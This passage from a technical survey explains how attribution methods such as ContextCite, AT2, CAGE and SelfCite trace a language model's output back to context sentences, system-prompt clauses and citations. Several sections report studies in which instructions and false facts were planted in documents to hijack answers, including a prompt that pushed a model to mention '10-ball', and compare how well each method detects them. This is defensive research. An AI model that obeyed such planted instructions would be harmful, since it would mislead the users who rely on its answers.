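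Removing sentences can also distort the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John, so the ablation adds a false statement as well as removing a true one. Because ContextCite removes about half the sentences at a time, the model also receives a text with gaps throughout, unlike most of its usual input. The ReAGent method uses another language model to replace the missing text, which keeps the input natural but may introduce new information.

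### Influence that passes through earlier output

If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", ContextCite would probably trace the birth year to the right sentence in the context. It might not trace the age to any sentence, because the birth year stays in the answer during rescoring and the model can still infer the age from it.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a framework called CAGE. It starts with any method that scores how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on the sentences generated before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1 for each generated sentence. It then follows the influence back to the prompt. Suppose the birth-year sentence depends 0.9 on a biography in the prompt and 0.1 on the question, while the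 age sentence depends 0.8 on the birth-year sentence and 0.1 each on the biography and the question. The biography's total influence on the age is

$$0.1+0.8\times0.9=0.82.$$

Counting only direct influence would give 0.1. For longer answers, CAGE puts the direct scores into a matrix $A$ and computes $A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\dots$, which adds up influence along paths of every length.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, measuring what fraction of the necessary sentences received close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. With plain sentence removal on Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44, which still left more than half of the necessary sentences with too much or too little credit. CAGE also did better on every test of whether removing the top-scoring sentences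 lowered the answer's probability. Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with methods that count only direct influence, but not with ContextCite or other surrogate models.

CAGE scales its shares to add up to 1, so it credits the prompt in full even when the model took a claim entirely from training, whereas ContextCite can return scores near zero. CAGE also drops negative scores, which removes any record of a source that made the statement less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that results got worse without these two rules, and they leave signed influence to future work.

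In conversations with tools, the chain from a claim back to its source can run through many turns. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single pass of attribution pointed to the preceding message, which confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance eligibility. The claim rested on the customer's health reason and an insurance record that the assistant had looked up much earlier. Tokengeist repeats the attribution at each earlier turn until it reaches something the model didn't write. Across four open models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 percent to 82–94 percent. Language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked a sample. Those answers record where the information came from, so the figures are weaker evidence of how removing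 it would have changed the output.

### Cost and closed models

Tracing one answer with 32 ablations takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it, although the runs can be done in parallel. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) treats the task as a bandit problem, in which the results so far guide the choice of the next trial. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits one surrogate across many examples, so a new answer needs few or no ablations of its own.

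ContextCite also needs token probabilities. The text-only comparisons that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested avoid this, but they take many queries. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, try to do most of the work in advance. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a small network to give each pair a number called its energy, which should be low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones. For a real pair $(x,y)$, training minimizes

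$$-\ln\frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y)+\sum h(x',y')},\qquad h(x,y)=e^{-E(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $E$ is the energy, $\tau$ is a constant and the sum runs over mismatched pairs. A further network then learns to choose the prompt sentences that have low energy with a given response sentence while the sentences left over have high energy.

Rezaee and colleagues' method takes 20,000 queries to the target model for training and none for attribution after that. They compare it with a text-only version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so their method uses fewer total queries after 20 prompts. Compared with a method that uses 32 queries per prompt, theirs would use fewer after 625 prompts.

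The savings come with lower accuracy. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote biographies from lists of facts. The researchers measured how well it preserved a target sentence when it saw only the selected facts, minus how well it did so without them. When a separate model judged whether the new text implied the target sentence, the energy method scored 0.11 and text-only LIME 0.13. The gap was much wider when measured by sentence similarity (0.02 against 0.30) or the target's log-likelihood (0.12 against 0.42). Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational. It learns which sentences tend to go together, which is weaker evidence than removing one and seeing the answer change. It would also have trouble with a fixed system prompt, because a clause in every conversation appears in both the mismatched and the real pairs.

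### When the sources are instructions

No published test seems to have applied ContextCite to the clauses of a system prompt. In the main experiments, the sources were sentences from articles, and every trial kept the instruction, such as a request to summarize the article in up to three sentences.

The closest evidence comes from prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put an injection into each article and checked whether ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source. On Llama-3-8B, it did so for 90 of 91 successful attacks. The main text reports a rate above 95 percent for both handwritten and computer-optimized attacks, but the appendix reports 90 and 85 percent on Phi-3-mini, from sets of about 20 examples each. In one miss, the injected instruction was to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player, and the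 model added the word to an otherwise ordinary answer. ContextCite ranked the injection among the top three sources but not first. Many system prompt clauses have similarly subtle effects.

A clause can also have a small effect on every sentence. Suppose a warmth clause raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05 in an answer of five sentences with 12 tokens each. Removing it lowers each sentence's log-probability by 0.6, making the sentence 1.8 times less likely. That is below the factor of two that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used as the threshold for a relevant source. The whole answer's log-probability drops by 3.0, making it 20 times less likely. An auditor who traced the answer sentence by sentence could therefore miss the clause. The real effect would probably be uneven, because once the first sentence is warm, the model can continue in the same tone without the clause.

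In examples that Rezaee and colleagues print, scoring methods disagree about how much a request influenced a sentence, and nobody removed the request to check which score was right. Several of the prompts end with a request to explain "like I'm five", which should affect the wording of the whole response. For a sentence about the phrase "half a dozen", their method gave the request a score of 0.82, while two language models asked to do the same scoring gave it 0 and 0.2. For a sentence about fuel octane, their method gave it 0 and both language models gave it 0.3.

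To test a prohibition, an auditor could use ContextCite to score a sentence the model never wrote, such as "We'll refund you in full", instead of its actual response, and check whether the clause against promising refunds has a negative coefficient. This covers only one wording of the promise. A more general approach would be to regenerate answers under each ablation and fit the surrogate to the share that promise a refund. With 20 answers for each of 32 ablations, this would take 640 answers.

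Clauses also depend on one another more than sentences in an article usually do. If a prompt says "Never promise refunds. Offer a voucher instead", removing the first sentence leaves "instead" referring to nothing. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a less obvious example. Researchers asked a model how long some workers would need to finish a puzzle and told it to report a smaller number than it had calculated. The model ignored that instruction in all five samples, and removing it changed none of the answers. When the researchers instead removed a requirement to convert the units, one of the five new answers did follow the instruction, giving 30 where the calculation gave 60. One answer is weak evidence, but it suggests that a clause with no effect in the full prompt can start to matter when other clauses are missing. ContextCite's scores average over prompts with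 about half the clauses missing, so a clause could score as influential even if it has no effect in the full prompt.

Other researchers have measured how parts of a prompt affect outputs across many inputs. *PMPO* (2025) masks one unit of a prompt at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the desired outputs across a batch of examples. This identifies clauses that help with a task, but doesn't show how a clause affected one disputed answer. *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (2024) masks individual words of a system prompt and scores the resulting outputs. Its importance scores varied from run to run and, according to the paper, can also depend on what the user asks.

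## How AT2 predicts influence from attention weights

ContextCite needs about 32 runs of the model to trace one answer. AT2 (Attribution with Attention) avoids most of that work by using attention weights, numbers the model already computes while it writes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry introduced it in April 2025 in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Researchers had been reading attention weights as explanations for years, with mixed results. AT2 uses ablations to learn which weights to rely on.

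### Attention heads and weights

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. Attention is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024.

A head computes three further vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, it compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, then turns the results into weights:

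$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j}},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, and the sum goes into the current token's vector.

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant is about to write "45", and one head computes $\beta$ as 3 for "45" on the returns page, 1 for "days" and 0 for "warehouse". Ignoring all other tokens, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A weight sets how much of a token's value the head takes in, but the effect on the output also depends on what the value contains and what later layers do with it, so a weight of 0.84 doesn't mean that the page's "45" is responsible for 84 percent of the answer. In the upper layers, the vector for "45" also already includes information from the words before it.

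### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. In one example, a classifier rated a film review as negative, with a high attention weight on "waste". They constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, and the classifier's output was still 0.01. They argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible.

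They also compared the weights with the effect of removing each word. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. It was about 0.375 higher on average when they replaced the recurrent part with one that processed each word separately. This suggests that much of the mismatch arose because the recurrent network mixes information between words. The vector at "was" also contains information about the words around it, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone.

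Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had imposed the alternative weights on a finished model, one review at a time, so no trained model had produced them. They also argued that attention could offer one explanation without offering the only one. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights, then used the ordinary and alternative weights to guide a simpler classifier. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The ordinary weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

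But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing. For attribution, those results matter more than the argument over alternative weights, because they compare attention directly with ablation.

Modern models also have hundreds of attention heads, whose weights must be combined. The usual method was to average them, which worked for one small model in the ContextCite experiments but not for the other. Before relying on averaging, an auditor would need to run ablations to find out whether it works for their model.

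### One coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry illustrate the problem with averaging attention weights over all heads. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a summary of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. For the added sentence, head 4 in layer 19 had high weights on those three numbers in the summary. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 had high weights on apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

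AT2 gives each head a coefficient instead. For a source $s$ and a stretch of output $Y$, it first adds up each head's attention to the source's tokens and averages the total over the output tokens. The attribution score is then a weighted sum over layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s),\qquad a_{\ell h}(s)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Y|}\sum_{i\in s}\alpha_{\ell h}(i,j).$$

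Here $\alpha_{\ell h}(i,j)$ is the head's attention to input token $i$ when the model generates output token $j$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. In an invented model with two heads, the first gives 0.6 of its attention to the shop's return rule and 0.05 to its opening hours, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Averaging the two heads barely separates the sentences, with scores of 0.35 and 0.275. Weighting the heads by coefficients of 2 and 0.1 gives scores of 1.21 and 0.15.

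Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learned the coefficients by running 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples. Each ablation blocked attention to about half of the source tokens in all layers and heads. They started with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging, and adjusted them until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original output. The resulting surrogate model works for new examples, whereas ContextCite fits a new one for each answer.

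Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 answers. After that, AT2 needs no more ablations. Scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software didn't store the attention weights and has to recompute them.

Training doesn't fix the size of the scores, though, because a correlation stays the same if every score doubles. Unlike a ContextCite coefficient, an AT2 score therefore shows only how a source ranks against others for the same output.

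### Results on context and reasoning

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions), with 400 examples from each. AT2 beat averaged attention and a gradient method on both the top-5 drop and the LDS. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions and answers, worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

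AT2 can also trace an answer to the model's own reasoning, the text that some models write before they reply. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, the sources were the reasoning and any context in the prompt, and AT2 again performed comparably to ablation. The two methods can still disagree on individual cases. For a question about how often television news favours the governing party, AT2 gave a substantial score to the sentence in the reasoning that stated the overall conclusion, but a surrogate fitted to 256 ablations did not. The model may have been able to reach that conclusion from the rest of its reasoning, in which case removing the sentence would have changed little.

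*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test on 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems. The researchers cut the reasoning off before a given sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those it gave when the sentence was there. This resampling captures everything that follows from a sentence. They also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and measured how much attention each sentence received from the 16 most concentrated heads. The correlation between this attention and the sentence's effect under resampling was only 0.22. When they instead blocked attention to a sentence and measured the direct change in later sentences, the correlation with the resampling results was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together.

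The gap exists partly because the methods measure different things. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and the model first pursued 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. A sentence that prompts a recheck could change the final answer through all the calculations after it, while the answer attends mostly to the last one. Bogdan and colleagues chose their heads for narrow focus and didn't fit them to ablation results, so the low correlation isn't a direct test of AT2, but it does show that choosing heads by how focused they look is a weak substitute for measuring effects.

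Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also used AT2 to improve answers. Each HotpotQA question comes with two passages needed to answer it and several distractors. On 4,000 questions, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and generating the answer again gave better results than using the full context, and better than selecting passages with averaged attention or 32 ablations. This is only indirect evidence that AT2 measures influence accurately, because a passage that misled the model would have had a large influence on the original answer, and an accurate method would keep it.

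### Planted instructions and planted facts

An independent comparison was less favourable. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted text in long contexts to make Llama-3.1-8B give a particular wrong answer. The planted text was an instruction in three datasets and false information in three others. Each method then picked five passages, and the table shows the share that contained planted text.

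| Planted text | Dataset | Averaged attention | AT2 | ContextCite | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Instruction | NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Instruction | QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| False facts | Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| False facts | HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| False facts | MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

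AT2 was better than averaging at finding instructions and worse at finding false facts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the useful heads vary with the task, so coefficients learned on one task may not work on another. Their explanation conflicts with the original finding that general training data was good enough, although the original tests didn't include planted text. On MuSiQue, AT2 took 2.6 seconds per answer, while ContextCite took 411.

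Repeated instructions are also hard to trace. The planted instruction appeared five times in each context, and removing one passage at a time found it with a precision of only 0.17 on MuSiQue, a clear case of overdetermination. Repetition also dilutes attention, because a head's weights add up to 1 and five tokens with identical keys can get at most a fifth each. AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues' method, reduces this dilution by keeping a random 40 percent of the passages, reading the attention, and repeating this 30 times. It also counts only the five most attended tokens in each passage, because attention collects on a few tokens such as full stops and the rest is mostly noise.

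### Where the method falls short

AT2 needs access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't provide. Wang and colleagues get around this by feeding the context and the finished answer to an open model. Using Llama-3.1-8B's attention, they located the planted instructions behind GPT-5's answers about as precisely as those behind Llama's own (0.68 against 0.69). This works here because the planted text spells out the answer. For a subtler clause, the open model's attention would show how that model connects the clause to the answer, which could differ from how the closed model connected them.

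AT2 also inherits the limits of the ablations it learns from. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared how four ablation-based and related methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after a model was fine-tuned on relevant knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, the two rankings overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale up to 1. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure because a passage still supports the answer after the model has learned the fact. As a measure of influence, though, a lower score can be correct, since the model no longer needs the passage. They didn't test AT2, which may have the opposite problem. A head could attend to "45 days" whether or not the model would have written the number anyway, and a fixed coefficient would give the page the same credit in both cases.

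AT2's formula, like ContextCite's, has no terms for combinations of sources. It is also less suited to text that makes a phrase less likely, because attention weights are never negative and a head's coefficient has the same sign for every source. A head that carries a prohibition in one conversation and a useful fact in another would therefore push both scores in the same direction. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead calculates signed scores, which distinguish sources that support a response from those that oppose it.

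Information can also reach the output indirectly. Before the assistant writes its first word, lower layers may have copied part of a system prompt clause into the vectors for the customer's question. The answer would then attend to the question, and AT2 would measure little attention to the clause. AT2's training may partly correct for this, because blocking a source in every layer also stops the indirect flow, but AT2 still computes its scores from direct attention alone.

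Learned coefficients also help little when information passes through the model's earlier turns. Tang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B's attention to trace customer-service conversations. Repeating the attribution turn by turn raised the share of original sources found from 21 to 88 percent with AT2, and from 19 to 89 percent with plain averaging. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows indirect influence from token to token, much as CAGE does from sentence to sentence.

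### Attention and obedience

Planted instructions that dictate an answer are easier to trace than most clauses in a system prompt. Rana (2026) studied prohibitions in *Semantic Gravity Wells* by asking Qwen2.5-7B to complete 2,500 prompts such as "Spill the ___" without using the obvious word. When the model would otherwise have given that word a probability of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the probability by 0.90 if the model obeyed and by 0.19 if it didn't. But the attention weights were almost the same in both cases. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both.

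The difference appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In failures, the feed-forward networks there, which process each token's vector separately, pushed harder towards the forbidden word. The attention heads' output also pushed against it less than in successes, although the attention weights were nearly equal. Rana averaged the weights over all heads, so a learned combination might distinguish failures from successes better. Still, an auditor who saw normal attention to "never promise refunds" couldn't conclude that the clause had worked.

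More attention doesn't reliably mean better compliance either. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took questions that models had answered correctly and added requirements that those answers already met. Some of the new answers were wrong, and the models tended to pay more attention to the requirements in those cases than when they answered correctly. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that where reasoning made a model worse at following instructions, it generally paid less attention to them while writing the answer. These results are compatible, because the first concerns failing the task and the second concerns breaking the instruction, but they show that neither high nor low attention is a general sign of failure.

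Blocking attention gives stronger evidence of influence than reading attention weights. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a model that processes images and text. The model listed letters from left to right by default, and from right to left when told to. The researchers blocked each of its 1,152 heads in turn from attending to the instruction, then blocked a set of 16 together. With those 16 blocked, the model returned to its default order in 98.4 percent of new lists. This supports AT2's premise that a few heads can matter far more than the rest, but it covers only one simple instruction, and other heads may handle a clause about tone or refunds. AT2's published coefficients come from ablating articles and reasoning, so an auditor tracing clauses would do better to retrain them on ablated system prompts.

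## How SelfCite trains a model to cite the text it used

ContextCite and AT2 trace an answer after the model has written it. A model can also cite as it writes, by putting a passage's number after each sentence. Developers have mostly trained models to cite passages that support their answers. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded a model for citing text that had influenced its answer, and measured that influence by ablation.

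### Grading citations by support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the older standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement $s$ passes if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the cited text. In one of the paper's examples, the cited paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The listener can accept that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the paragraph never mentions his age. The test doesn't check whether the paragraph is accurate or where the system got the age.

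Rashkin and colleagues relied on human annotators. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the judgment in a benchmark called ALCE, which uses an entailment model to decide whether one text implies another. Let $\phi(E,s)$ be 1 if the cited passages $E$ together imply the statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the average of $\phi(E,s)$ over all statements, with 0 for a statement that has no citation.

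Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation $c$ scores 0 if its statement failed on recall. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning that it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it:

$$\phi(\{c\},s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(E\setminus\{c\},s)=1.$$

Suppose the shoe shop's returns page has three sentences. The first gives the 45-day limit, the second requires items to come back in their original box, and the third gives the opening hours. The assistant writes, "You have 45 days to send them back in the original box." If it cites the first two sentences, recall and precision are both 1. If it cites only the first, both are 0, because that sentence doesn't mention the box. If it cites all three, recall is still 1 but precision falls to 2/3.

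A model can do well on both measures while citing text it never used. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any passages, then used a search program to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was still 26.7 percent. When ChatGPT had five passages to read and cited them itself, recall was 73.6 percent, but it could also have written some of the correctly cited sentences from memory and matched them to a passage afterwards.

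Support also became the usual target for training. *LongCite* (2024) fine-tuned models on examples of cited answers and switched from citing fixed 128-token chunks to citing sentences, because the chunks often cut sentences in half. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) used rewards and graded the results with ALCE's measures. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) still checks for support by having a language model judge whether each cited snippet contains key information from the claim.

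### A reward from two ablations

In SelfCite, the context $C$ is a list of numbered sentences. The model writes a statement $r$ and then the numbers of the sentences it cites, which together make up the set $E$. Two rescoring tests measure how good the citation is. The first is the drop in the statement's log-probability when the cited sentences are missing:

$$\text{drop}=\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E).$$

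A large drop means that the model needed the cited text. The second test removes everything else and measures how well the probability holds:

$$\text{hold}=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C).$$

A value near zero or above means that the cited text was enough. The user's question and the earlier part of the answer stay in place throughout. When the two are added, the term for the full context cancels:

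$$\text{reward}=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E).$$

Suppose the log-probability of the sentence about the boots is −2 when the model has both rules, −5 with only the 45-day limit, −7 with only the box rule and −10 with neither, and that the opening hours make no difference.

| Cited sentences | Log-probability with only these | Log-probability without these | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
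| limit and box (correct) | −2 | −10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| limit (box missing) | −5 | −7 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| limit, box and opening hours (one superfluous) | −2 | −10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Leaving out the box rule lowers the reward from 8 to 2, but adding the opening hours doesn't change it. The extra citation would lower ALCE's precision. SelfCite's reward doesn't count citations, so an unnecessary sentence affects it only if the sentence distracts or helps the model. Chuang and colleagues therefore separately exclude any candidate that cites more than 384 tokens, unless they all come from one sentence.

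If the page gives the 45-day limit twice, citing only one copy adds little reward for that fact because the other copy remains in the context. Citing both gets the full reward, so SelfCite can handle this kind of overdetermination as long as the model proposes both copies together.

If the model knew a fact from training, every candidate citation for it scores close to zero. SelfCite still keeps the highest-scoring one because it has no minimum reward. A cutoff would be easy to add, and Chuang and colleagues used one when they converted ContextCite's scores into citations for comparison, ignoring any sentence that scored below 1.5.

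### From choosing citations to learning them

The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-N sampling. The model writes its answer as usual, then generates 10 alternative lists of citations for each statement. SelfCite keeps the list with the highest reward and leaves the statement unchanged. Removing duplicates left an average of only 4.8 lists per statement, and SelfCite couldn't select a good citation that the model never proposed.

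In one example, a model summarizing a government report on privacy wrote a statement that drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. Its first list of citations left out 302 and wrongly included 305. The reward was only slightly higher for the correct list (0.578) than for the first one (0.547).

Best-of-N takes extra computation for every answer. Preference optimization avoids this by training the model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. Chuang and colleagues built the pairs from 2,000 documents with questions. Both responses in a pair contain the same statements, but the better one has the citations chosen by best-of-N. They used SimPO, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the other without keeping a second copy of the model for reference.

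The better responses tended to cite slightly more text, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of choosing better citations. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random citations of nearby sentences to the worse response until both cited the same number of sentences. On HotpotQA, training with the extra citations raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.1 to 71.5. Training without them lowered it to 60.5 and lengthened the average citation from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens.

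### Results on LongBench-Cite

Chuang and colleagues tested SelfCite on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark from the LongCite project with five datasets of questions and summaries based on long documents. GPT-4o judges the precision and recall of the citations. They started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to cite using labelled examples.

| System | Average F1 | Tokens per citation |
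|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 19.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.6 | 220 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted | 67.2 | 132 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 | 93 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B with best-of-N | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B with SimPO | 77.9 | 106 |
| LongCite-8B with SimPO, then best-of-N | 79.1 | 95 |
| Claude's citation feature (3.5 Sonnet) | 81.3 | 89 |

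SimPO alone captured most of the gain, so the trained model can keep most of it without running ablations when it answers. Its answer accuracy hardly changed (69.8 against 69.6). Claude's lead came mostly from DuReader, a Chinese dataset, where it scored 93.2 against 80.3 for the best version of SelfCite. SelfCite did better on two of the other four datasets. All these models are old now, so their ranking matters less than how much the reward improved the same starting model.

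Both parts of the reward helped. With best-of-N on HotpotQA, the drop alone raised F1 from a baseline of 64.1 to 66.6, the hold alone raised it to 67.0, and their sum raised it to 68.8. Choosing the longest citation gave 65.1, with lower precision than the baseline. Choosing the citation that the model itself considered most probable gave 63.4, slightly below the baseline. More training didn't always help. With 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, F1 fell back to 64.4 and citations grew to 195 tokens, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the model drifting away from its training data.

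These scores measure support, because GPT-4o judged whether the cited text backs up the statement. The gain of 5.3 points means that rewarding influence also led the model to better evidence, but it doesn't measure how often the citations name text the model used. ContextCite is designed to measure influence, yet it scored below LongCite-8B even with 256 ablations. Chuang and colleagues say SelfCite does better than ContextCite because it only has to rank a few plausible candidates, while ContextCite has to estimate every sentence's importance from scratch. The benchmark may also contribute to the difference, because it counts a cited sentence as an error if it influenced the statement but doesn't support it. A more direct test of influence would compare the drop and hold for citations on new documents before and after training.

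Later projects use the reward to discourage superfluous citations. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses another language model to judge the citations and penalize irrelevant ones, so that a search agent can't get a high score by citing every document it finds. *RSAT* (2026), which trains small models to cite cells in a table, has one reward for citing few cells and another for faithfulness. When the researchers removed the faithfulness reward, Qwen 7B's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. The model still cited a few real cells in the correct format, but its choice of cells was "essentially random". *REFACT* (2026) includes a reward for whether the cited content can answer the question. This reward resembles SelfCite's hold term, and adding it gave the best average results for both model sizes.

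### Citation features in commercial models

Companies that sell access to models, including Anthropic with its *Citations* feature, mostly describe citations as passages that support a model's claims. Anthropic's software splits documents into sentences, and Claude writes citations in a standard format that the software converts into exact quotations and positions. Developers can also define their own blocks for Claude to cite. Claude also receives a document's title and an optional "context" field, but it can't cite them. Anthropic's sample request puts "This is a trustworthy document." in the context field. That sentence could make Claude more willing to repeat what the document contains, but no citation would show its influence.

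OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* advises developers to give each block of text an ID and have the model write that ID between special markers. It recommends markers that closely match those used to train OpenAI's models, because unfamiliar formats cause more errors. It also suggests instructing the model to cite only sources that directly support the text. OpenAI's web search documentation refers to influence rather than support, describing the marked part of an answer as the place "where those sources were used". Google's similar feature for Gemini links segments of an answer to web pages.

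Cohere's *RAG Citations* offers two modes for answers that appear as the model writes them. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes the whole answer before adding citations. In "fast" mode, it cites as it writes. Cohere says these citations mark the moment the model uses a piece of outside text, but are slightly less relevant. The timing of a citation doesn't show whether the passage influenced the answer, because a model can use a passage and cite it later, or cite an unused passage in the middle of a sentence. Neither Cohere nor Anthropic describes checking a citation by removing the document, but a developer can do this by resending the request without it.

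### Citing clauses of a system prompt

No published work seems to have trained a model to cite the system prompt clauses that shaped its own answer. The closest systems are guard models, which check another model's behaviour against written rules. *DynaGuard* (2025) explains violations of rules the operator supplies, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reasons about a developer's policy before deciding. *SingGuard* (2026) goes further by requiring the training answers to match the title of a rule currently in force.

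*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 10,939 training examples with an explanation and the complete set of violated rules, from policies of up to 100 rules. Some examples differ only in a change to the policy or the behaviour that alters whether the behaviour complies. SingGuard's training data includes similar changes, such as narrowing a rule so that an unsafe example becomes safe. Such changes teach the guard to base its verdict on the wording of the rule. However, the verdict only covers compliance, so a guard could report that the shop assistant broke the rule against promising refunds, but not that the warmth clause produced its apology.

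Existing citation features wouldn't show which instruction produced a part of the output. A developer could paste the clauses into a document as separate blocks and let Claude cite them, but a citation would then mean that a clause supports a claim, and an instruction like "Be warm" isn't evidence for anything. Training models to state what they relied on hasn't solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found that their trained models credited only 34 to 37 percent of influential notes in the system prompt, even when the request for attribution mentioned system prompts.

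SelfCite's method could in principle work for clauses. A developer would number them, have the model cite clause numbers after each sentence, and calculate the reward by removing clauses while keeping the customer's question and the returns page. One obstacle is the lack of labelled examples to start from. Chuang and colleagues tried a substitute for such examples when training Llama-3.1-8B to cite documents. They used about 11,000 answers whose citations came from ContextCite. This gave an F1 of 65.7, which SimPO and best-of-N raised to 71.5. Answer accuracy fell from 71.7 to 64.6 after the training on ContextCite citations, probably because the training data included no general instructions.

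Prohibitions would be harder, because rescoring barely detects when a clause has kept a sentence out. Citing "never promise refunds" would receive almost no reward even if the clause had prevented a promise, and a developer would still have to decide which sentence, if any, to attach the citation to.

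## Whether citations point to the source that was used

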